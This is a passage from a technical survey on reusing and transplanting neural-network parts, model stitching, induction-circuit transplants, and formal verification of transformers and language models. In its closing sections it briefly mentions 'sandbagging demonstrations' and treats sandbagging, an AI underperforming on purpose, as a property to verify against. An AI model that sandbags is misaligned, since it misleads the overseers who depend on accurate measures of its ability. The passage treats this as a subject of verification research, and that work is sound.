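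Two modules from the same network, when combined, made a two-class classifier about as good as one trained for the purpose. A module from a better network could also improve a weak one. Pan and Rajan trained a network on only 500 examples of the digit 5 and 6,000 of every other digit. When they replaced its module for 5 with the one from a better network, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.7%.

Modules from different datasets worked less well together. Pairs of a digit and a letter were 5.4 points less accurate on average than a newly trained network, and pairs of a digit and a Japanese character were 8.3 points less accurate. For 1 and I, the modules scored 57%, barely better than guessing, while a new network scored 96.3%. The module for 1 had learned to tell a 1 from the other nine digits but had seen no letters in training, so in contract terms, its guarantee holds only if the image shows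 a digit.

Their follow-up, *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021), supports this explanation. In larger image classifiers, mixing modules from two datasets gave accuracy 12.1 points lower than training a new model. The gap fell to 7.6 points when the researchers removed from each module the units that responded to the other module's class.

Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023) made the modules smaller in *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* by masking whole convolution kernels, which are small pattern detectors that slide across an image. They also added a small head that turns a network's ten scores into a yes or no. Their first method, CNNSplitter, searched for masks with a genetic algorithm. Its modules kept 57% of the kernels on average and lost 2.9 points of accuracy when recombined. GradSplitter,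 which trains the masks and heads together, kept 37% and lost 0.6 points. They also built classifiers by picking the best module for each class from ten networks, each trained on an uneven sample of the data. These classifiers beat the best of the ten networks by about 5 points.

Even these modules are far bigger than the ones from MODA, which trains for separation from the start and needs only 2.7% of the weights for a class. They are bigger because each module has its own copy of every layer it needs, which avoids the harder problem of making one module work with another's internal vectors. The modules share only the input image, and only their final scores are combined. Qi and colleagues noticed that one network's scores could be consistently larger than another's, so they rescaled the scores before using a module from one network to patch the other.

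### Copying matrices between related language models

A transplant in the stricter sense puts trained weights in the middle of another network, where they have to work with its vectors. In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) did this with single weight matrices in two pairs of closely related language models. One pair was Phi-3-mini and its update, Phi-3.5-mini. The other was Gemma-2-2B and a version of it trained further to follow instructions.

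The researchers gave both models in a pair the same mathematics problems and ranked the matrices by how much the average size of their outputs differed between the two. They then copied the top 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 matrices from the better model into the weaker one, matching them by name and shape, with no adapter or further training. The test had 50 problems, and its results are easiest to judge as numbers of correct answers:

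| Models | Limit on answer length | Recipient before | Donor | Recipient after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 32 tokens | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Phi | 64 tokens | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Phi | 128 tokens | 8 | 15 | 13 |
| Gemma | 512 tokens | 3 | 15 | 7 |

The rise from 16% to 20% in the second row is a gain of two questions out of 50. Yoon and colleagues describe the first row as recovering 300% of the gap between the models, but that gap was one question and the gain was three. They also used the same 50 problems to choose how many matrices to copy, which favours lucky results, and they report no comparison with matrices copied at random.

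The Gemma result involves a larger gap, but it is weak evidence for the researchers' view that the ability is located in a few places. The best transplant copied 64 matrices, about a third of the 182 such matrices in Gemma-2-2B (seven in each of 26 blocks), and closed a third of the gap.

The experiment does show that a model can still work with dozens of matrices from a related model. Separately trained models are much less compatible, as Li and Shen found when they averaged the weights of two. Related models are probably compatible because further training leaves most of their shared conventions in place.

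### Joining separately trained networks with an adapter

When two networks have no common starting point, researchers can join them with a fitted adapter, a method called stitching. The first layers of one network process the input, the adapter translates the resulting vector, and the last layers of the other network produce the answer. For the two small networks whose hidden units were in opposite orders, the adapter would be a matrix that swaps two numbers.

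*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares two common ways to fit an adapter. In direct matching, researchers run the same inputs through both networks and choose the adapter that brings the first network's vectors closest to the second's. In task loss matching, they train the adapter to make the final answers right, even if the vectors it produces differ from the second network's.

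Teerapittayanon, Comiter and colleagues (2023) used direct matching in *StitchNet* to build new image classifiers from old ones. They cut five classifiers into 48 fragments and fitted the adapters on 32 photographs of cats and dogs. They calculated each adapter by least squares and multiplied it into the next fragment's weights, so the finished network has no extra layers. The best of the 89 new networks told cats from dogs with 95% accuracy, compared with 85% for the best of the originals. This comparison favours the new networks because the originals had learned to sort photographs into a thousand classes. However, at least three of the originals needed more than 320 training images to reach 95%.

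StitchNet uses something like a type check to decide which fragments to join. It computes a score called centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when images with similar vectors in one network also have similar vectors in the other. Stitched networks with an overall score above 0.9 were accurate, but so were some with low scores, so the check rejects combinations that would have worked.

A test based on how similar two networks' activations are may reject nearly all the joins that work. *KLAS* (Sanyal, Iyer et al., 2026) compared several measures on a set of joins that had worked well between a small and a large vision model. Selecting joins by CKA, a measure of activation similarity, found only 5.5% of the set, while the paper's own measure found 88.9%. The paper's measure compares the class probabilities from simple classifiers attached at each possible joining point. Both measures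 require running the two networks on data, whereas a type checker needs only the labels. The joined networks in this study also needed fine-tuning.

### Stitching language models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined smaller and larger language models from the same family, trained on the same data. They fitted two adapters for each pair, one in each direction, by direct matching between the residual streams. They also penalised the adapters if translating a vector there and back changed it. The losses, in nats, were:

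| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller model first, larger second | Larger model first, smaller second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

A model assembled at random would do far worse than any of these combinations, so a simple linear translation preserves much of the information the second half uses. But no combination did better than the smaller model alone. The 9B Gemma model gave the correct token a probability about 2.5 times smaller when it continued from the 2B model's vectors than when it continued from its own. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits the result. However, the Gemma and Pythia combinations did worse than even the weaker model, so the translation must also lose some information.

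Translating the 2B model's vectors into the 9B model's space and back raised the loss only from 2.52 to 2.53, so the translation preserves the information. This doesn't show that the larger model can use it, because the penalty trained the two adapters to undo each other.

An adapter can also carry labels from one model to the other. Probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property in a model's vectors, worked about as well on converted vectors from the larger Pythia model when trained on the smaller one as when trained directly on the larger one. Vectors that make Gemma answer in another language worked after conversion for some languages but poorly for others. The smaller model's dictionary of features needed more training before it described the larger model well, but starting from it reduced the usual computation by 30% to 50% at high accuracy.

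### What a working adapter shows

Researchers first used stitching to measure whether two networks represent things in the same way. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) defends this use by arguing that if the adapter is too simple to solve any of the task itself, good answers must come from what the two networks already have in common.

Later experiments cast doubt on this. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that feeding vectors from a late layer of one small image classifier through an adapter into an early layer of another still gave high accuracy. An early layer normally receives information about edges and textures, which is of little use in a late layer. The researchers suggest that the adapter doesn't reproduce the vectors the early layer normally receives, but produces different ones that lead to similar answers.

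Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched image classifiers to networks trained on different tasks and different kinds of data. Stitching worked even with clustered random noise. This could work because, if each class has its own cluster, the adapter only has to map each cluster to a region that the receiving layers assign to the right class. The vectors then distinguish the classes but contain no other information about the images.

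Suppose one network recognises boats by their shape and another by the water around them. An adapter could join the first half of one to the second half of the other, and the joined network might classify every ordinary photograph correctly. For a photograph of a boat in a garage, its answer would depend on which cue its first half had kept. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) traces the problem to differences in what each network ignores, which ordinary stitching does not account for.

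A good score means that the second half can produce the right answers from the translated vectors, but a label such as "boat shape" could still be false after the translation. That may not matter to an engineer who only wants a working classifier, provided the inputs stay similar to those in the test, but it matters a great deal to anyone relying on the labels.

### A circuit copied into a random network

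The most informative transplant so far used an untrained recipient. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) studied why briefly training a language model on one set of texts helps it learn from another. They trained a donor, a 12-layer transformer with 127 million parameters, on 100 million words of English. They then removed its original vocabulary by replacing its table of token vectors, its output matrix and its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Finally, they trained it on new English text and compared it with a model that started from random weights.

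Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is on average. After 30 million words, the donor's perplexity was 70.9 and the random model's was 88.4. Knowledge of English explains little of this head start. After 10 million words, the best English donor lowered perplexity by 45%, and German and Turkish donors lowered it by 35% and 37%.

The researchers suspected an induction circuit, which completes repeated patterns. After reading "a b c a b", it predicts "c". It works in two steps:

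1. A previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and records that token's identity. The vector for "c" now also contains "preceded by b".
2. At the second "b", an induction head in a later layer looks for a token marked "preceded by b". It finds "c" and copies it to the prediction.

These steps do not depend on what the tokens mean, so the circuit could still work after the vocabulary is lost. The donor's circuit used two previous-token heads and four induction heads.

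To test the idea, Fittschen and colleagues copied groups of parts into a random model at the same positions and trained it on 30 million words. They also did the reverse, giving the same parts of the donor new random weights before training. The scores are shares of the donor's gain over the random model:

| Parts | Copied into a random model | Randomised in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 (the first layer) | 14% | 30% |
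| The six circuit heads | 15% | 59% |
| Layer 0 and the six circuit heads | 79% | 6% |
| Layer 0 and six other heads | 37% | 28% |
| Six other heads | −12% | 97% |

Layer 0 and the six heads bring most of the gain, and the donor loses nearly all of that gain without them. Adding six other heads from the same layers to layer 0 helped much less, and those heads on their own made the model worse. These results, shown in the last two rows, help rule out that any trained weights are a better starting point than random ones.

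The second row is the most useful for the question of labels, because the six heads recovered only 15% of the gain even though they were intact, in their usual positions and the right shape for the residual stream. They added far more once layer 0 was present.

### The missing input

A previous-token head has to attend one position back, whatever the tokens are. But it computes its query and key vectors from the residual stream, which contains a lot of information about particular tokens. For the head's attention not to depend on the tokens, the stream must contain something that is the same at every position.

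Layer 0's MLP adds a constant vector to every token's residual stream. The model rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position. When an attention head's query and key come from this constant, only the difference between their angles affects the attention score, so the head can select a token purely by its distance.

Fittschen and colleagues confirmed that two attention heads in the donor network depended on the constant part of the MLP's output. One, a previous-token head, normally gave 99% of its attention to the preceding token. This fell to 3% when they set the MLP's output to zero, and returned to 100% when they replaced the output with its average, which keeps only the constant part. The other, an induction head, failed and recovered in the same way.

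The six heads therefore have a hidden dependency, like a software function that relies on a global variable. It is hard to find by looking at individual neurons, because no single neuron produces the constant. Of the MLP's 2,688 neurons, 2,080 push in the same direction, and it takes 649 of them to produce 90% of the result. So the researchers copied all of layer 0, which brought the transplant to 9.7 million parameters, or 7.7% of the model.

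### Building the circuit by hand

Copied weights might still contain some hidden knowledge of language. To exclude this, Fittschen and colleagues wrote the circuit into a random model themselves. They used the donor's head positions and some statistics measured on it with random tokens, but none of its weights. They reserved separate sets of 64 directions in the residual stream, which they call codes, for each kind of token information:

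1. Three heads in layer 0 attend from each token to itself and write its identity into the current-token code.
2. Layer 0's MLP writes the constant.
3. Two previous-token heads use the constant to attend one place back, and write the identity they find there into the previous-token code.
4. Four induction heads compare the current-token code at the present position with the previous-token code at earlier ones. Where the two match, they copy the token into a third code.

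The researchers built the constant from small contributions by thousands of neurons in the MLP. Each neuron multiplies two readings of its input, one of them after a smooth step similar to relu, and writes the product along its own direction. The product is positive on average if the two readings usually have the same sign, and negative if they usually have opposite signs. The researchers tilted the write directions of neurons with a positive average slightly towards a chosen direction, and those of neurons with a negative average slightly away from it. Both kinds then push towards the chosen direction on average, and these pushes add up to the constant. They had found this pattern in the donor, and donors trained on German and Turkish have it too.

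The previous-token heads depend on a short calculation. The model rotates different pairs of numbers in the query and key at different speeds. For the fast pairs, the researchers set the angles so that the contribution to the score, F, is greatest at a distance of one token:

```
F(d)     = sum of A · cos(θ · (d − 1))
score(d) ≈ F(d) − F(2)
```

Here d is the distance, θ is a pair's speed and A is its strength. The slow pairs hardly turn over short distances, so they can supply the fixed amount −F(2). The score is then positive one token back, zero two tokens back and negative beyond that. Doubling the constant makes every term four times as large but doesn't change the signs, so the heads still work when the constant is the wrong size. The units in the small hand-set and learned networks did not, which is why one of the swaps between them failed.

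Before training, the four induction heads gave 74% to 81% of their attention to the right token. After training on 30 million words, the model reached a perplexity of 70.5, a gain equal to 102% of the donor's. The hand-built circuit therefore did better than the copied one, perhaps because the copied heads had been fitted to vectors from other parts of the donor that the random model lacked.

The design amounts to a list of what each part accepts and returns:

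```
layer 0 heads         token                                    → current-token code
layer 0 MLP           any input                                → constant
previous-token heads  constant, current-token code             → previous-token code
induction heads       current-token code, previous-token code  → copied-token code
```

These lines are close to type labels. A checker that had them could reject the transplant of six heads without layer 0, because nothing in the random model supplies the constant or the current-token code. A checker that compared only shapes would accept it. The labels have a definite meaning because the researchers chose which directions hold each code. Training made the equivalent choices in the donor, and finding them took a long investigation of one small circuit.

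The list covers only the inside of the circuit. The new model's token vectors and output matrix were random at first, so it could not turn the copied-token code into a prediction. It learned to do this by training on 30 million words, and the researchers measured every share of the donor's gain after this training.

The benefit is also temporary. A randomly initialized model forms its own induction heads after training on about 15 to 30 million words, and by 300 million words the English donor's advantage is below 1%. Fittschen and colleagues studied one circuit in one small architecture, and the previous-token mechanism depends on how that architecture encodes position.

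### What makes a transplant work

A part can work in a new network if something supplies the conventions that its weights don't specify. Shared ancestry supplies them for the Phi and Gemma models, and for separately trained experts that keep the same frozen layers. An adapter estimates the conventions from examples, and retraining lets the recipient network adjust to the part. The remaining option is to use an interface that people already know, such as the photographs and class scores used by the per-class modules, or the codes used by the hand-built circuit.

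Software could check only some of these conditions beforehand. It can check ancestry from a record, as with the experts in FlexMoRE. Only a test can show whether an adapter or retraining works, and the result holds only for inputs like those tested. Comparing labels could reveal a missing input before anyone runs the network, but only when the interface is known, and so far people have had to design such interfaces or work them out one circuit at a time.

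## Whether checked parts add up to a checked network

Verifying a network part by part is easier in one respect than moving parts into another network. Each part keeps its original neighbours, so its label can use the network's existing scale and coordinates. But each part's guarantee still has to satisfy the next part's assumption. Parts that depend on each other in many small ways need long labels, and a checker that uses short ones must assume the worst case for everything they omit.

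### How uncertainty accumulates

If a checker guarantees one layer's output only to within 0.01, and each of the next ten layers can at most double an error, the final output could be wrong by up to 0.01 × 2¹⁰ = 10.24. The real error may be far smaller, since layers can also shrink or cancel errors, but a sound checker can't use a smaller bound without a proof.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the general rule for a proof that simplifies one layer at a time:

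```
error after a layer ≤ K · (error before it) + new error from simplifying it
```

K is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can multiply the difference between two inputs. If each of the ten layers also adds a new error of 0.01, the bound rises from 10.24 to 20.47. The bound depends heavily on K. With a K of 1.1 instead of 2, ten layers would multiply the original error by at most 2.6.

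Failure probabilities also add up across parts. If 100 parts each meet their contract with 99% probability, the union bound on the chance that at least one fails is 100 × 1% = 100%, so the guaranteed probability that all of them work is 0. If the failures were independent, that probability would be about 37%, but there is no reason to assume independence when the parts process the same input. Without that assumption, guaranteeing 99% for the whole would require each part to work with 99.99% probability.

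CoVeNN kept this growth under control by searching for intervals that suited one particular property.

### Why attention loosens the bounds

An attention head scores each token by taking the dot product of a query vector and the token's key vector. A step called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors.

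Range analysis loses information in the dot product. Suppose a token attends to itself, and its query and key are the same vector, with 64 coordinates between −1 and 1. A number times itself is never negative, so the dot product lies between 0 and 64. Range analysis treats the two vectors as unrelated and gives a range of −64 to 64. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) notes that dot products occur throughout a transformer and argues that even a well-regarded bounding method may be too loose for real models.

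It also loses the information that softmax weights add up to 1. If two tokens have scores between −1 and 1, each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If both tokens have the value 10, the output is always 10, but multiplying each weight's interval by 10 and adding the results gives a range of 2.4 to 17.6.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) removes the looseness in this last example. It takes an interval for each score and a fixed value for each token, and finds the exact minimum of the weighted average. Raising one score while the others stay fixed moves the average in only one direction, so the minimum can be reached with every score at one end of its interval. With 128 tokens, that leaves 2¹²⁸ combinations, but the minimum can be found by giving the tokens with the lowest values their highest possible scores and the other tokens their lowest. Once the tokens are sorted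 by value, only the cutoff between the two groups is unknown, and there are 129 cutoffs to try. For the two tokens above, the method returns exactly 10.

The method can't recover relations between the scores. If two scores are always equal, both weights are always 0.5, and tokens with the values 10 and 0 always give 5. But if the method is given only that each score lies between −1 and 1, it allows any output from 1.2 to 8.8. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no sound method can get a tighter bound from separate score intervals, so tightening it requires a label that records how the scores relate, as with h1 − h2.

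One test of the method used small transformers that tell a handwritten 0 from a 1 by dividing the image into 16 patches. When every pixel could change by up to 0.03, the share of correctly classified images with a proof of robustness rose from 20.3% under a standard method to 77.8%. For all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. In artificial test problems, the share fell from 18% with four tokens to 0.7% with 16 and zero with 32 or more. Prompts for language models often contain thousands of tokens. Searches for counterexamples still left a small positive safety margin on average, so at least some of the failed proofs probably resulted from loose bounds.

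### How large a network verifiers can handle

An annual competition compares verifiers on standard problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results for 13 tools on hardware of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines a refined form of range analysis with a search that splits hard cases into smaller ones. Some of its results were:

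| Networks | Number of weights | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Image classifier with 200 classes | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |

The winner had more trouble with the transformers than with a network about 1,800 times their size. The transformers are also simplified, with two or three layers and an easier form of normalisation, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The questions allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255.

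The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. In some of the VGG-16 questions, only one pixel changes. Another benchmark includes image generators with up to 68 million weights, some built with transformers. The winner settled 20 of the benchmark's 21 questions, but only five inputs vary there, compared with 3,072 for the small vision transformers.

A tool called ACT scored a perfect 200 on the vision transformer benchmark, but this doesn't show that vision transformers are no longer a problem. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the questions for which they could find a counterexample, so a faulty tool that called everything safe would also score 200. On other benchmarks, ACT received ten penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Even α,β-CROWN received one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. A method can be sound in theory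 while the program that implements it has a bug. The runner-up, Vibecheck, received no penalties, although its developers had the AI coding agent Claude Code write it in two months.

Outside the competition, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports verifying next-token predictions on the full GPT-2, with 124 million weights, in about 18 seconds per sample. This is a large increase in the size of transformers verified. But each proof covers only a bounded neighbourhood of one input, not everything a user might type.

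Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how proofs about single blocks might combine into a proof about a whole language model. They start with a set containing the vectors for a sentence and for versions of it with words replaced by synonyms. A verifier computes a range for the first block's output. If that range fits inside the box that the second block's proof assumes, the two proofs can be joined, and the same step is repeated for each block up to the last.

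The ranges proved for earlier blocks don't yet fit inside the input boxes assumed for later ones. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the assumed box is about five times too small. Enlarging it would let the earlier proof connect, but it would also widen the later block's output range and move the mismatch further along the network. Ladner and Althoff suggest spending more computation on tighter ranges or retraining the blocks to be less sensitive. Retraining would amount to building in modularity to make verification easier.

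### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A verifier might need less computation if someone first worked out how the network does its job. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on a task called Max-of-K, in which a network reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and returns the largest. They used a transformer with one attention head and no MLP block, and trained 151 copies from different random starts. The copies averaged 99.92% accuracy.

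There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences, so a computer can prove the exact accuracy by testing every one. Trying them all takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and would soon become impossible as the sequences got longer.

To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues studied the weights. They found that the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Because the head averages over tokens, they could also prove that correct answers on simple sequences guarantee correct answers on harder ones. For example, the network must answer 50 for 7, 3, 50, 12 if it answers 50 for every simplified version that keeps the largest and last numbers and repeats just one of the others, such as 7, 7, 50, 12 and 3, 3, 50, 12. The proof then has to check only combinations of three numbers.

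An even shorter proof uses the fact that the attention a number receives barely depends on the last number in the sequence. It groups together all numbers far enough below the largest and assumes the worst case for the group.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
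| Group the smaller numbers | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared terms | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The correction in the last row restores another lost relation. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of y + (z − y), where y and z lie between 0 and 1. The true minimum is 0. Minimising the two terms separately gives 0 + (−1) = −1, because y takes a different value in each. Moving the −y into the first term before minimising gives the correct answer, 0. Gross and colleagues used a version of this step wherever two parts of the network depended on the same number, and it doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

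Across strategies, shorter proofs used more understanding of the network, and among proofs of the same kind, more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations on both accuracy and simplicity.

### Small errors that nobody can explain

The main obstacle was in the attention head, where a single matrix gives the score for each pair of numbers. One pattern in this matrix, "larger numbers get more attention", is about 620 times as strong as the next, and replacing the matrix with this pattern leaves only a small error. But the matrix is a product of several others, and multiplying them out requires much of the computation that a short proof is meant to avoid.

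Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each of the original matrices instead. Each simplification also left a small error, and they had to assume in the proof that these errors combined in the worst possible way, much as the adversarial search did for VPD's unneeded pieces. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the guarantee was trivial. The errors don't actually combine this way, but the researchers knew no way to show that without multiplying out the matrices. They suspect that often no short explanation exists.

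This is a serious problem for short labels because it arose even in a one-layer, one-head network whose algorithm the researchers understood well. A proof has to bound the remaining noise, even though people can ignore it when they just want to know how the network finds the largest number.

Later work has tried to extend the method. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features*, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied networks that had learned group operations, which combine two elements according to a fixed table, and found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. People still had to write each proof by hand for a particular model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to generate a proof from a crosscoder, a dictionary of features in which each feature can describe several layers at once.

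The generated proof gives no useful bound for a full model, but its errors are small enough to be informative within a single MLP layer. Much of the error there comes from several features acting on the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on such overlaps. In a small model that writes children's stories, the penalty raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's activity from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer retained 63% of the full crosscoder's performance in that layer, compared with 10% without the penalty.

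A proof built on features also needs the features to match the model. Ladner and Althoff replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In the worst layer of one sparse autoencoder for GPT-2, the overlap was 0.27, so only eight or nine of the 20 stayed the same. Part of the change came from GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of such substitutions. The autoencoder also reproduced the model's vectors less and less accurately in later layers. Retraining it with the verifier's bounds as part of the loss cut the proven gap by about 90% in the layer tested, but only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed the same.

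Some programmers who work with proof assistants conclude that type theory for learned components has to wait until interpretability researchers find out what the components do. They expect the type theory to take a moderate amount of work after that, and good developer tools to take much more. In the meantime, they see more use for proofs about the ordinary code around a network, such as a proof that it never leaks memory. Max-of-K supports this view for labels that describe a part's role, since every saving there came from knowing the algorithm. Interval labels don't have to wait, because CoVeNN finds them without any information about what the numbers mean.

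### Translating the weights into code

If attention layers are hard to analyse, another option is to convert the network into something easier to analyse. Samuel Gélineau (gelisam), the programmer behind the parity-bot and sandbagging demonstrations, asks for funding to train a coding model that takes weights as input and returns a program in *Fine-tuning a coding model to bypass the difficulty of verifying attention layers*. The aim is to train networks that have attention layers and provably satisfy a safety property. Ordinary tools for checking code won't work because the analysis has to be differentiable, so that training can use its result to adjust the weights.

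The hand-set network from the start shows why code could help. It returns y when x is 1 and z when x is 0, so a translator might produce this:

```
if x ≥ 0.5 then y else z
```

A checker can immediately verify that the result lies between 0 and 1 if y and z do. It can also determine that only one of y and z affects the result, which range analysis of the weights did not detect.

But the program may not match the network. Although they agree to within 0.7% on the task's eight inputs, the program returns 0.5 and the network returns about 0.007 when x, y and z are all 0.5. A proof about the program applies to the network only where somebody has also proved that the two agree, and that second proof must deal with the network's layers, including attention. Gélineau also warns that the conversion may be too difficult even for powerful coding models, and that the code may be unsuitable for analysis.

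An exact translation always exists, because a program can write out every multiplication in the network, but that program would be as hard to analyse as the weights. The coding model therefore has to find a simpler program that is still close enough to the network. Gross and colleagues faced the same compromise, and their shorter descriptions of the network gave weaker guarantees.

Unreadable code is a smaller problem. Gélineau expects the code to be unreadable and hopes that this will allow training on synthetic data. If a sound checker accepts both the program and its agreement with the network, nobody has to read either, though people still have to understand the property.

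### Verified code in place of the network

The mismatch would not matter if people used the program instead of the network. Max Tegmark argues for this approach in *Provably Safe AI* (2025). Powerful networks would discover algorithms, then write them as ordinary software with a proof that the software meets a specification. A person would write the specification and run a proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines of Python. This could work even if the code and the proof were too long to read, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

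The success rates that Tegmark gives come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). Vericoding means generating verified code from a formal specification. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, and off-the-shelf language models succeeded on 82% of those in the language Dafny, 44% of those in Rust with the verifier Verus, and 27% of those in Lean. Adding a description in ordinary language made no significant difference. For the easier task of proving existing Dafny code correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

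By November 2025, Tegmark's team was also working on a proof for Signal, a messaging app that people already use. If success rates keep rising, the effort needed to prove things about code will become a weaker objection to the plan.

However, these results concern code that people wrote or specified, and they don't show that a model can turn its own abilities into a program. Tegmark conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence, because cats can't write code and people can write down a modest fraction of what they know. The talk's main example is an algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, which a human expert would write down for others to verify instead of steering the rocket personally. Rocket guidance suits this plan because engineers can state the goal in equations. People recognise faces easily but can't write down how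 they do it, and it isn't obvious that a more intelligent system could express that skill as a short program.

### Stating the property

All of these methods need a precise statement of what to prove. gelisam treats writing that statement as a separate task from finding an efficient proof, and at first assumed that realistic properties would be far more complicated than parity-bot's rule about the top row. Sandbagging turned out to need almost the same analysis. But the sandbagging demonstration used addition, where a formula gives the right answer for every input, and there is no comparable formula for whether a reply is honest or harmful.

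The safeNLP benchmark, described by Ladner and colleagues, replaces a property of language with one that a verifier can handle. One of its two networks has to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, however the user words the question. The designers generated rewordings of each question and used a separate language model to convert them into vectors. They then drew the smallest box that contains the vectors, and the verifier has to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

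These networks have only about 4,000 weights, and α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 statements in the benchmark, proving 418 and refuting 662. A box can contain points that no sentence produces, so some of the 662 failures may never occur in use. A rewording the designers didn't think of can also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.
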